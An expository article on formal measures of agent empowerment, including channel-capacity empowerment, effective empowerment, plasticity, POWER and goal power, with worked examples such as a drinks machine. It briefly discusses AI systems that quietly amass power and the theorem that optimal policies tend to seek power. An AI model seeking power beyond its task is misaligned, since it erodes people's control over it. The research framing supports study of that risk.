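# Formal measures of empowerment for artificial agents: how they differ and what their disagreement means for cooperation

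## What is a measure of empowerment?

A measure of empowerment assigns a number or a rank to how much an agent could bring about. The agent may be a person, a robot, an animal or a computer program. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates the idea with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, even if it never chooses to leave.

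The technical use of "empowerment" dates from 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied a measure from communication theory to agents. Later researchers devised measures of which goals an agent can attain, whether one agent can do everything another can, or how much a whole group can do. These measures can assign different values to the same capability change, which is any change in what an agent can bring about, such as a new option, a more reliable action or a lost tool. The disagreement matters in practice mainly when several agents act on the same world and one of them has to judge whether a change was good for another.

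### Agents, states and actions

Most of the literature uses the same simple model of the world. At each moment the world is in some state, which records everything relevant to what happens next. The agent picks an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each available action in each state. For example, a person in front of a stiff door can either push or wait. Pushing opens the door nine times in ten, and waiting leaves it shut. These transition probabilities are properties of the door, while the person's policy determines whether they push always, never or on the toss of a coin.

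The next state depends only on the present state and action, but a modeller can include relevant history in the state. The agent doesn't have to see the whole state. For example, a robot with a poor camera gets only a sensor reading that depends on the state.

With several agents the model becomes a Markov game. All the agents choose at the same time, and their actions together fix the chances of the next state. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a game between a human h and a robot r, with transition probabilities

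P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r),

the probability of reaching state s′ from state s when the human takes action a_h and the robot takes action a_r. Game theorists normally give each player a payoff as well. Work on empowerment usually leaves the payoffs out.

From the human's side, the robot is part of the environment. Once the robot's policy π_r is fixed, averaging over the robot's actions gives the human an ordinary set of transition probabilities:

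P(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ π_r(a_r | s) P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r), summed over a_r.

Suppose the robot controls a bolt on the stiff door and unlocks it half the time. The human's push now opens the door with probability 0.45. If the robot stops unlocking the bolt, pushing never opens the door. The human has the same body and the same two actions as before, but can bring about less. So calculating one agent's empowerment in a shared world requires an assumption about the other agents' policies.

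### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Several of the measures rely on three quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. When n outcomes are equally likely the entropy is log₂ n, so four outcomes make 2 bits and eight make 3.

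Mutual information is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X. Suppose Ann puts a coin in a box, heads or tails up, and a faulty mechanism turns it over one time in ten before Ben looks inside. If Ann chooses heads and tails equally often, what Ben sees has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew Ann's choice would still be unsure whether the mechanism had turned the coin, and that uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits.

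This figure depends on Ann's habits. If Ann chooses heads nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.21 bits, although the box is the same. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case over all the ways in which Ann might choose:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x).

For this box, Ann does best by choosing each side of the coin equally often, which gives a capacity of 0.53 bits. If the mechanism turned the coin over half the time, the capacity would be zero, because Ben would learn nothing about Ann's choice. The capacity would be a full bit if it turned the coin over every time, since Ben could always work out her choice by reversing what he saw. Capacity depends on how well the results distinguish the choices, not on whether anybody got the result they wanted.

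Capacity empowerment, the 2005 measure, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's action to a later state or sensor reading. The action corresponds to Ann's choice, and the later state or reading corresponds to what Ben sees.

### Why do without a reward?

In reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an artificial agent, a designer specifies a reward for each state and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The designer therefore has to know what the task is. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins with a question that doesn't depend on a task: is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open and without comparing possible lives with and without one. Salge, Glackin and Polani treat this as a judgement about preparedness, which they want to measure.

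They ask that the number be local, so that an agent can compute it from what it knows of its own surroundings. They also want it to be universal, with one formula for money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium, and independent of any particular task. Their reason is a biological hypothesis that natural selection gives too little feedback to shape a separate response to every situation, so evolution may have equipped organisms with some general sense of being well placed.

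The case for using empowerment in artificial helpers is different. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) cite arguments that human goals change and that an observer cannot reliably identify them. Their robot therefore works with a wide set of goals a person might have, without holding any belief about which ones the person actually has.

Because empowerment leaves out reward, an agent that maximises it will not go to the state somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered, as Salge and colleagues concede. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves a link between the two under strong conditions. A human's effective empowerment, the mutual information that actual behaviour generates, gives a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward. The proof needs a long horizon and assumes that every way of spreading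 reward over the states is equally likely. Human wishes do not fit this assumption. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Because the theorem concerns an average over all conceivable preferences, it gives no guarantee for a person with ordinary ones.

### Three uses

An agent can use a measure of empowerment as its objective, moving towards states from which it could do more. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents this way in a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Without any reward from the game, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of its 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without reward. They made tools, killed zombies and, early in training, built shelters out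 of plants and crafting tables. They needed no separate incentive to survive, because an agent loses all control when it dies. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) examines how several such agents behave together when each pursues only its own empowerment.

An observer can also use a measure of empowerment to gauge someone else's power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes using empowerment to assess how capable a language-model agent is, whereas the usual tests count rewards on particular tasks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worry both about an AI system that quietly amasses power and about people who lose theirs through many small, unremarkable transfers. These two concerns may require different measures. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which concerns a person who takes advice from an AI system,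 measures the person's power by what he or she can still secure, and the adviser's by how far its messages can move the world from the course the person would otherwise have taken. The adviser's measure fully counts its power to destroy.

The remaining use of empowerment is as an objective for an assistant, which chooses actions to raise a human's empowerment without first working out what the human wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), the assistant helps write code. The researchers train it on the longest continuation of the human's text that is still sufficiently predictable to a language model. The assistant learns to supply the routine parts and to stop when the human has a real decision to make.

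A fault in the measure does more harm in some of these uses than in others. A game-playing agent that wastes its time on pointless forms of control harms nobody, but an assistant with the same fault may give a person a great deal of pointless control and withhold the help they wanted. Heitzig and Potham raise roughly this objection to capacity empowerment as a helper's objective, arguing that it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals.

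### What a measure leaves open

Even after choosing a formula, one must decide how far ahead to look. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, computed capacity empowerment for every cell of a small grid world at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. At 32 steps, an agent can get from almost any cell to almost any other, so nearly all the cells score alike and the measure no longer helps in choosing between them. At one step, only the walls right beside the agent affect the score. To avoid relying on a single horizon, they add up the scores for many horizons and give the longer ones less weight, though one must then choose the weight.

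An agent's empowerment also depends on what counts as an outcome. Ji and colleagues put a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When all 42 variables of the scene counted, including the ant's joint angles, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When only the position of the ball counted, it walked to the ball. In the game Crafter, they counted only what the agent was carrying. Had they included its health, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill for making itself ill. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that for continuous quantities the score can also depend on how finely they are measured, and may grow without limit in an idealised world without noise.

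Some measures also need goals. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as the set of states in which the desired condition is true. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let a goal concern a whole course of events, so a goal can be "never enter the room". In both cases the score is relative to a goal family, the set of possible goals the modeller has listed, so changing the list can change the score of the same agent in the same state.

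The last choice is whose capabilities to count, and according to whom. An assistant that counts only its user's capabilities may take options away from a bystander. An agent can also be wrong about its own capabilities. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the control an agent believes it has, what its environment makes possible, and what it can actually do. Most people would want to measure what the agent can actually do, but the paper offers no operational definition of it.

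### Two changes to compare

A drinks machine shows how these choices interact. An agent may press one of two buttons, once. One button always gives tea and the other always gives coffee. The goal family contains tea, coffee, soup and hot chocolate, the last two of which the agent cannot get.

Change X adds six buttons, each of which lights a lamp of a different colour. None of the lamps matches any goal. Change Y adds two buttons, one for soup and one for hot chocolate. Neither change removes anything or makes the old buttons less reliable.

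| | Outcomes the agent can reliably reach | Of these, goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 |
| After change X | 8 | 2 |
| After change Y | 4 | 4 |

The most similar published construction is by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Their robot can either let a human operate a board of switches that is irrelevant to any goal, or freeze the board and let the human move towards the goals.

The description of the machine already includes all four choices. The horizon is a single press, an outcome is a drink or a lit lamp, the goals are the four drinks, and only one agent counts. If the lamps were at the back of the machine, where the agent's sensors could not detect them, a measure defined on sensor readings would no longer count them as six separate outcomes. If the family of goals included signalling to a friend across the room, the coloured lamps would be useful, and the six new buttons would no longer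 be an instance of change X.

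## How does channel capacity measure empowerment?

For the drinks machine, capacity empowerment is 1 bit before any change. It rises to 3 bits after change X, which adds six coloured lamps, and to 2 bits after change Y, which adds soup and hot chocolate. The lamps raise the score more than the new drinks do only because there are more lamps. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure like this, which quantifies how much an agent could do regardless of what any action or outcome means.

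### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* draws partly on board games. In Othello, a player with more available moves is better off on average, other things being equal. Channel capacity handles two problems that make counting actions less useful outside board games: several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

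The measure also needs a rule for when two results count as different. A companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), gives the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The book ends up the same, but the reader feels a different hand move. The paper counts only differences that the agent's own sensors register. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

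Suppose the agent chooses n actions in advance, carries them out and then reads its sensor once. Its n-step capacity empowerment in state s is

E_n(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_n ; S_n | s), over all distributions p(a₁, …, a_n),

where A₁ to A_n are the actions and S_n is the sensor reading after the last of them. The calculation treats each whole sequence as one input to the channel, so five actions and three steps make 125 inputs.

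In a deterministic world each sequence leads to exactly one reading. Someone who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left about the reading, and the mutual information reduces to the entropy H(S_n). This entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The agent can arrange that by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing evenly among them. As Salge and colleagues show, it follows that

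E_n(s) = log₂(number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach in n steps).

On an endless grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells), 3.70 bits for two (13 cells) and 5.93 bits for five (61 cells). Klyubin and colleagues also tested a maze of 100 cells, where ten-step empowerment was generally higher in cells with a shorter average walking distance to the others. A predator would affect empowerment but not the distances in the maze, because a dead agent has no empowerment.

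### A noisy machine

Suppose the tea and coffee buttons become unreliable, so that each delivers the intended drink with probability 0.9 and the other drink with probability 0.1. This is the same channel as the faulty coin box, so the capacity is again 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, almost half a bit less than with reliable buttons.

A fraction of a bit has an exact meaning only over many uses of the channel. With a suitable code, the agent could send a little over 500 reliable bits in 1,000 presses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that any capacity can be interpreted this way. The figure of 0.9 is more informative for someone who wants one cup of coffee, since they aren't sending a code.

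### Why maximise over the actions?

Channel capacity maximises mutual information over the agent's action probabilities. Assuming that the agent picks every action equally often would be easier, but it can understate the agent's choice of outcomes. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) gives an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same state and the last leads to a different one. If the agent picks evenly, it almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Putting half the probability on the last action and sharing the other half among the other 99 gives 1 bit, which reflects the two outcomes the agent can choose between.

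Long horizons cause the same problem. In another of their examples, one of three states is a trap. From a state with two useful actions, most of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in the trap. If the agent picks evenly among the possible sequences, its effective number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five. With the maximisation, it stays at 2.

The maximising distribution serves only to score the state, and an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't have to draw its actions from it. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that standard empowerment-based controllers use one distribution to probe what is possible and a separate one to choose actions.

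### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In noisy worlds, the maximum usually has no simple formula. The standard way to compute it is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability. (Other starting values also work, but none may be zero, because the algorithm can't raise a zero.)
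2. Average over the sequences to find the overall probability p(s) of each outcome.
3. For each sequence a, compute how far its own outcomes depart from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)], summed over the outcomes.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Sequences with unusual outcomes gain.
5. Return to step 2. The current estimate of the capacity is the average of d(a), and the algorithm stops when the estimate barely changes.

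Each of the 100 actions starts with probability 0.01. The common outcome has probability 0.99, so d is about 0.014 bits for each duplicate and 6.64 bits for the odd action. Step 4 raises the odd action's weight from 0.01 to 1. The 99 duplicates rise only to 0.0101 each, which also adds up to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has probability 0.5. Every d is now exactly 1 bit, and further rounds change nothing.

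At the maximum, all the sequences in use have the same d, which equals the capacity. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) interpret this geometrically in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. If d is treated as a distance, capacity empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every distribution of outcomes the agent can bring about. A highly empowered state is central in this sense, though it may not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grid worlds, a key gives access to extra cells, and an agent that maximises capacity fetches the key before walking to the centre.

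The drawback is the amount of computation required. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) observes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. With five actions and ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences.

### Variants of the measure

The 2005 formula doesn't specify which sensor to use. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid and recalculated the five-step scores. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers the scores nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises them, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's position as well as its own. But if the sensor doesn't register the box, a pushable box has no effect on the scores, and every cell scores 5.93 bits.

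An agent may also not know which state it is in. Suppose that in half of all rooms, flipping the switch up turns the lamp on, and in the other half, flipping it down does. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment, but an agent that doesn't know has none, because as far as it knows, each switch position has a 50% chance of lighting the lamp. Salge and colleagues report that knowing more about the state never lowers average empowerment.

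The original formula is open-loop, which means the agent commits to all n actions before it starts. In a closed-loop version, it can react to what it sees on the way. Suppose an agent has two turns and a lamp that is off, with a button that toggles the lamp with probability 0.9. The best open-loop plans are to wait twice, which leaves the lamp off, or to press once, which lights it with probability 0.9. Pressing twice would usually turn it off again. The open-loop capacity is 0.76 bits. A closed-loop agent can press, look, and press again only if the lamp is still off. This lights the lamp with probability 0.99 and raises the capacity to 0.96 bits. Feedback therefore removes most of the shortfall from the one-bit maximum in this example, although Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios.

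One can also measure empowerment over the whole trajectory instead of only the last reading. On the empty grid, two steps lead to 13 cells by 25 routes, so the endpoint measure gives 3.70 bits and the whole-trajectory measure gives 4.64. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop measure of whole trajectories. It can't exceed T log₂|A| for T steps and |A| actions, and it reaches that limit on the empty grid.

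Once an agent reacts to what it sees, ordinary mutual information no longer isolates what the agent controls. If a man carries an umbrella whenever it rained the day before, the record of his umbrella reveals a good deal about the weather, although his umbrella has no effect on it. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only the influence of actions on what follows:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t ; O_t | O₁, …, O_{t−1}), summed over t.

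Each term is the amount of information the actions so far give about the observation O_t, beyond what earlier observations gave. For the umbrella, every term is zero. Philippe Capdepuy built closed-loop empowerment on this quantity in 2011, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues maximise it in their version.

### Effective empowerment

All these variants maximise over what the agent might do, but effective empowerment does not. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define it for a human as the mutual information between the present action and a state some random number of steps ahead, calculated from how the human and the assistant actually behave. They sum these amounts over time, giving later ones less weight.

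Myers and colleagues made the change partly because an assistant can observe what people do but has no record of the other ways they might have behaved. They also want the assistant to help people reach the states they try to reach, not every possible state.

Effective empowerment cannot exceed the capacity of the same channel, but it can rank states differently. Suppose one machine has eight reliable buttons and the agent always presses the one for tea. The capacity is 3 bits, but the effective empowerment is zero because the action and its result are both predictable. At a second machine, the agent chooses evenly between tea and coffee and both measures give 1 bit, so this machine ranks higher on effective empowerment but lower on capacity.

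A person who knows exactly what to do in every situation, and always does it, scores zero, which is awkward for a measure of how well off a person is. The measure makes more sense for a group of people with different aims, or for one person whose aims vary, because different aims then lead to different actions.

Agents also behave differently depending on which of the two measures they maximise. Ji, Levine and colleagues trained agents on a simulated hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The agent that maximised capacity climbed to the top, where it had the most options, while the agent that maximised effective empowerment learned a set of distinct routes down.

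### Plasticity

Directed information can also run from observations to actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use it to define plasticity, the extent to which what an agent observes shapes what it does:

P = max I(O → A), over a set of environments.

Empowerment is the corresponding maximum of I(A → O) over a set of agents. When the agent and environment are both fixed, there is no maximum to take, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

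Abel and colleagues then prove that empowerment and plasticity limit each other. For a given agent and environment, over the same stretch of time, the influence of actions on observations plus the influence of observations on actions equals the total mutual information between the two. That total can't exceed the amount of information that either the actions or the observations could carry, whichever is less. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, empowerment and plasticity together come to at most 10 bits, so an agent with 10 bits of one has none of the other.

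Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse has the most to learn in the first room, and from there to the last it gradually has less to learn and more control.

The theorem still allows an agent well below the ceiling to gain empowerment and plasticity at the same time, and it allows any agent to alternate between periods of learning and periods of control. It also applies to the empowerment an agent actually exercises, not to its capacity. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, under the definition of plasticity, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its own actions already determine everything it will observe. This includes an agent that explores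 an unfamiliar maze and remembers the way out. They suggest that a version based on the agent's memory or beliefs would avoid this problem.

### Estimating empowerment from data

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs known transition probabilities and a manageable list of actions. Researchers rarely have either for robots and language models, so they train neural networks to estimate empowerment from recorded behaviour. Most of these estimators measure the effective empowerment of the agent's current policy, which may be far below the channel capacity.

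Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, try to get closer to the maximum without new trials. Their method learns 50 skills, each a different way of behaving, and a model that predicts where each skill would lead. It adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures as easy to tell apart as possible, then uses the resulting mutual information as the estimate of empowerment.

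For a simulated ant in a maze, the empowerment estimate was highest at the junctions and low in the dead ends. It fell sharply at the entrances of teleporters that send the ant to a random place. When the ant had a ball, the estimate rose as the ant approached it, dropped when the ant kicked it away and rose again when the ant caught up with it. Four older estimators, adapted to the same recorded data, gave maps that were noisy or nearly uniform, or whose values were wildly large. Garg and colleagues could judge the maps only by whether they looked sensible, because nobody can compute the true values in such environments. As an indirect check, they rewarded exploring agents for reaching states with high estimates. The agents learned faster in five combinations of task and data and about as well as before in the others.

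In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner describe an estimator they built for agents that read and write text. It first converts observations and actions into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then learns to pick the true later observation from a set of decoys, once with the agent's action as input and once without. The estimate of effective empowerment is how much better it does with the action.

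In two text games where the researchers could calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Rewording the observations hardly affected the estimates, whereas the error of a method that counts outcomes was about six times as large in one game.

The results were mixed when models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, were tested on realistic tasks. In three of four areas of WebArena, a test of web browsing, agents with more empowerment also earned more reward. Empowerment and reward were unrelated in the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. On customer-service tasks for an airline, larger models had more empowerment and did better. On similar tasks for a shop, where all the models failed almost every time, the smallest models scored highest on empowerment.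 They invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

The estimator was more useful for spotting important moments. In a version of the shopping administration site where agents had to find a password, its estimates averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure also shows how much error to expect.

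### Does it matter what the outcomes are for?

The error messages illustrate the main objection to capacity empowerment, which is that it counts useless outcomes the same as useful ones. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv accepted this from the beginning. In their companion paper, they imagine an animal that lives in darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash were useless.

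Defenders of the measure reply that this indifference makes it independent of any task. Ji, Levine and colleagues give this some mathematical support. They consider a world with finitely many states, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent that learns the rewards and then picks its best skill can expect a reward at least proportional to the mutual information between its skills and the states they lead to.

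That guarantees a minimum, but the state with more capacity isn't necessarily better, as two states modelled on their own counterexample show. In the first, the agent has two actions, each of which hits its own target with probability 0.9 and the other target with probability 0.1. In the second, it has three actions, each of which hits its own target with probability 0.7 and each of the other two with probability 0.15. The capacities are 0.531 and 0.404 bits. If every target has a random reward from a standard normal distribution and the agent chooses after seeing the rewards, it earns slightly more on average in the second state (0.465) than in the first (0.451), despite having less capacity there.

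The gap can grow without limit when some states matter more than others. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that an agent can then have arbitrarily high capacity and gain almost nothing from it, because it controls things that matter little. The reply is therefore most convincing for an agent exploring a world that nobody knows anything about in advance. It is weaker for an assistant, whose designer knows at least that people care more about drinks than about lamps. Goal power uses that knowledge and leaves out the six lamps, but somebody has to supply the list of goals.

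## How do goal-based measures count what an agent can attain?

To calculate a goal-based measure, one takes a range of things an agent might want, works out how well it could do at each, and combines the results. The best-known measure of this kind, POWER, represents wants as reward functions. Goal power represents them as conditions that either hold or don't, such as "the door is open".

### POWER

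Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examined the claim that highly capable agents tend to seek power whatever their aims. They needed a definition of power, and took it to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. POWER averages the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, with two corrections:

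POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The remaining total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns it into an average per step.

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states, which we can picture as rooms. Each room has an independent reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a sealed room, the agent gets that room's reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. If the agent can also move next door and stay there, it picks the better room, and its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. If it must return immediately after moving next door, it can collect a better reward there only every other step, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

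They argue that POWER tracks control over the future better than capacity empowerment does. Their main example has the structure of two railway networks. In both, a traveller takes the coast train or the hill train on the first day and reaches the north town or the south town on the second. In one network, the coast train runs only to the north town and the hill train only to the south town. In the other, both trains stop at a junction, so either train can lead to either town. Capacity empowerment is 1 bit in both networks, at one step and at two. But a traveller who wants to take the coast train and reach the south town can do so only in the network with the junction. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.62 without the junction and 0.67 with it.

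The example counts against the version of capacity that uses only the last state. The capacity from actions to whole trajectories is 1 bit without the junction and 2 bits with it. Turner and colleagues accept that a trajectory version might handle their cases, as does *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which repeats the comparison. They still prefer POWER, partly because capacity requires an arbitrary horizon. In another of their examples, the score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

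### Which rewards, and how clever an agent?

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution puts all the reward on the sealed room, that room has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues address this dependence with a theorem about shuffling which state gets which reward. For any starting distribution, in at least half of the distributions this shuffling produces, the room with a neighbour to settle in has at least as much POWER as the room whose neighbour sends the agent back.

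The theorem compares states by their structure and doesn't help to pick a distribution for a particular agent. For the drinks machine, suppose each outcome lasts once the agent has reached it. With independent uniform rewards for every outcome, POWER is 0.67 before any change, 0.89 after change X (six lamps) and 0.80 after change Y (soup and hot chocolate). X scores higher than Y, as it does on capacity. If lamps always have zero reward, POWER stays at 0.67 after X and is still 0.80 after Y.

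Letting reward distributions differ between states creates another problem, however. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* objects that POWER confuses control with luck, since a state has high POWER if the agent gets high reward there whatever it does. An agent with only one possible future, with a fixed reward of 0.9, scores 0.9, while an agent that can choose between two futures, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, scores 0.67. Giving every state the same reward distribution removes the luck, but the measure then gives lamps as much weight as drinks.

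POWER also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 0.5. It scores 0.75 once it knows how to reach the three easy states and 0.83 if it knows how to reach all five.

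### Capability for a single goal

Heitzig and Potham avoid rewards, which have no natural scale. In their measure, the person's capability for goal g in state s is a number C(s, g) between 0 and 1. They want it to satisfy six axioms:

- C1: It depends only on how likely each course of events is when the person pursues g and everyone else behaves as the model predicts.
- C2: It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching g.
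- C3: It is 1 if g already holds and less than 1 otherwise, because a goal may stop mattering before the person reaches it.
- C4: If g doesn't hold yet and the game isn't over, it depends only on the probabilities of the capabilities at the next step.
- C5: That dependence is continuous and strictly increasing.
- C6: If two states lead to the same next state with the same probability, the capability there doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher.

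The last three axioms make it possible to apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the basis of expected-utility theory. Heitzig and Potham use it to prove that, before the goal is reached or the game ends,

C(s, g) = F(E[f(C(s′, g))]),

where s′ is the next state and F and f are continuous, strictly increasing functions.

Many functions fit. One could take f(x) = x² and F(y) = γ√y, and then an even chance of reaching the goal at the next step would give a capability of 0.71γ. Heitzig and Potham considered adding stricter axioms but thought them hard to defend outside the theory of rational choice. They therefore made what they call a pragmatic choice of the simplest functions, f(x) = x and F(y) = γy. The recursion becomes:

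- C(s, g) = 1 if g holds in s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if the game ends in s without g;
- C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

This makes C the discounted probability of attaining the goal. The axioms alone don't give it that meaning.

Suppose a person has two turns to open the stiff door, each push works nine times in ten, and γ is 0.95. On the last turn the capability is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. On the first turn it is 0.95 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.855) = 0.936. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow γ = 1, because they score a fixed number of steps. With γ = 1, the capability on the first turn is the probability of opening the door within two turns, 0.99.

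### From many goals to one number

Goal power combines these capabilities over the whole goal family. Heitzig and Potham derive its form from seven more axioms, each of which rules out some of the remaining formulas.

| Axiom | Requirement | Form that remains |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Only the capabilities matter, not which goal has which | A symmetric function of the capabilities |
| I2 | The score is continuous and rises with each capability | A continuous, increasing one |
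| I3 | A goal with equal capability in two states doesn't affect their order | F(Σ f(C)), where F and f may depend on the number of goals |
| I4 | Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | The same F and f for any number of goals, with f(0) = 0 |
| I5 | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | f curves upwards |
| I6 | Multiplying every capability by the same factor leaves the order of states unchanged | f(x) = αx^ζ, with ζ > 1 |
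| I7 | Scores add when two games are independent and each goal joins one from each game | F(y) = λ log₂(y/α) |

The step to a sum is a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1959. For I6, the candidates are positive powers, negative powers and logarithms. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined at zero, and some goals do have zero capability, so only positive powers survive. I5 then requires an exponent above 1. For I7, imagine one machine that offers two certain goals and another that offers four. Together they offer eight pairs, and a logarithm makes 1 bit and 2 bits add up to 3. Setting λ = 1 gives the result in bits:

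I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goal family.

The axioms imply everything in the table, with one reservation about I7. Its proof takes the capability for a joint goal to be the product of the two separate capabilities, which isn't exactly true under the chosen recursion. For example, if γ is 0.99 and two goals can each be reached with certainty in one step, both capabilities are 0.99. The joint goal can also be reached with certainty in one step, so its capability is 0.99, while the product is about 0.98. The scores therefore add exactly only in the limit of no discounting.

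*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) already used the same formula, the logarithm of a sum of powers. Heitzig and Potham derived the sum from axioms much like I1 to I3, but they chose the power function rather than deriving it, and they called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". They also restricted goals to sets of states that cannot be reached from one another, such as sets of final states. The 2026 recursion doesn't need that restriction because it stops at the first success.

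### What does the exponent do?

In the drinks machine, goal power is 1 bit before any change, 1 bit after the lamps and 2 bits after soup and hot chocolate, if one ignores discounting. The exponent ζ makes no difference here because every drink is either certain or impossible. It matters when success is uncertain:

| What the agent can attain | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two goals, for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
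| Either of two goals, with probability 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Either of two goals, with probability 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.03 | −0.54 |
| Any of four goals, with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
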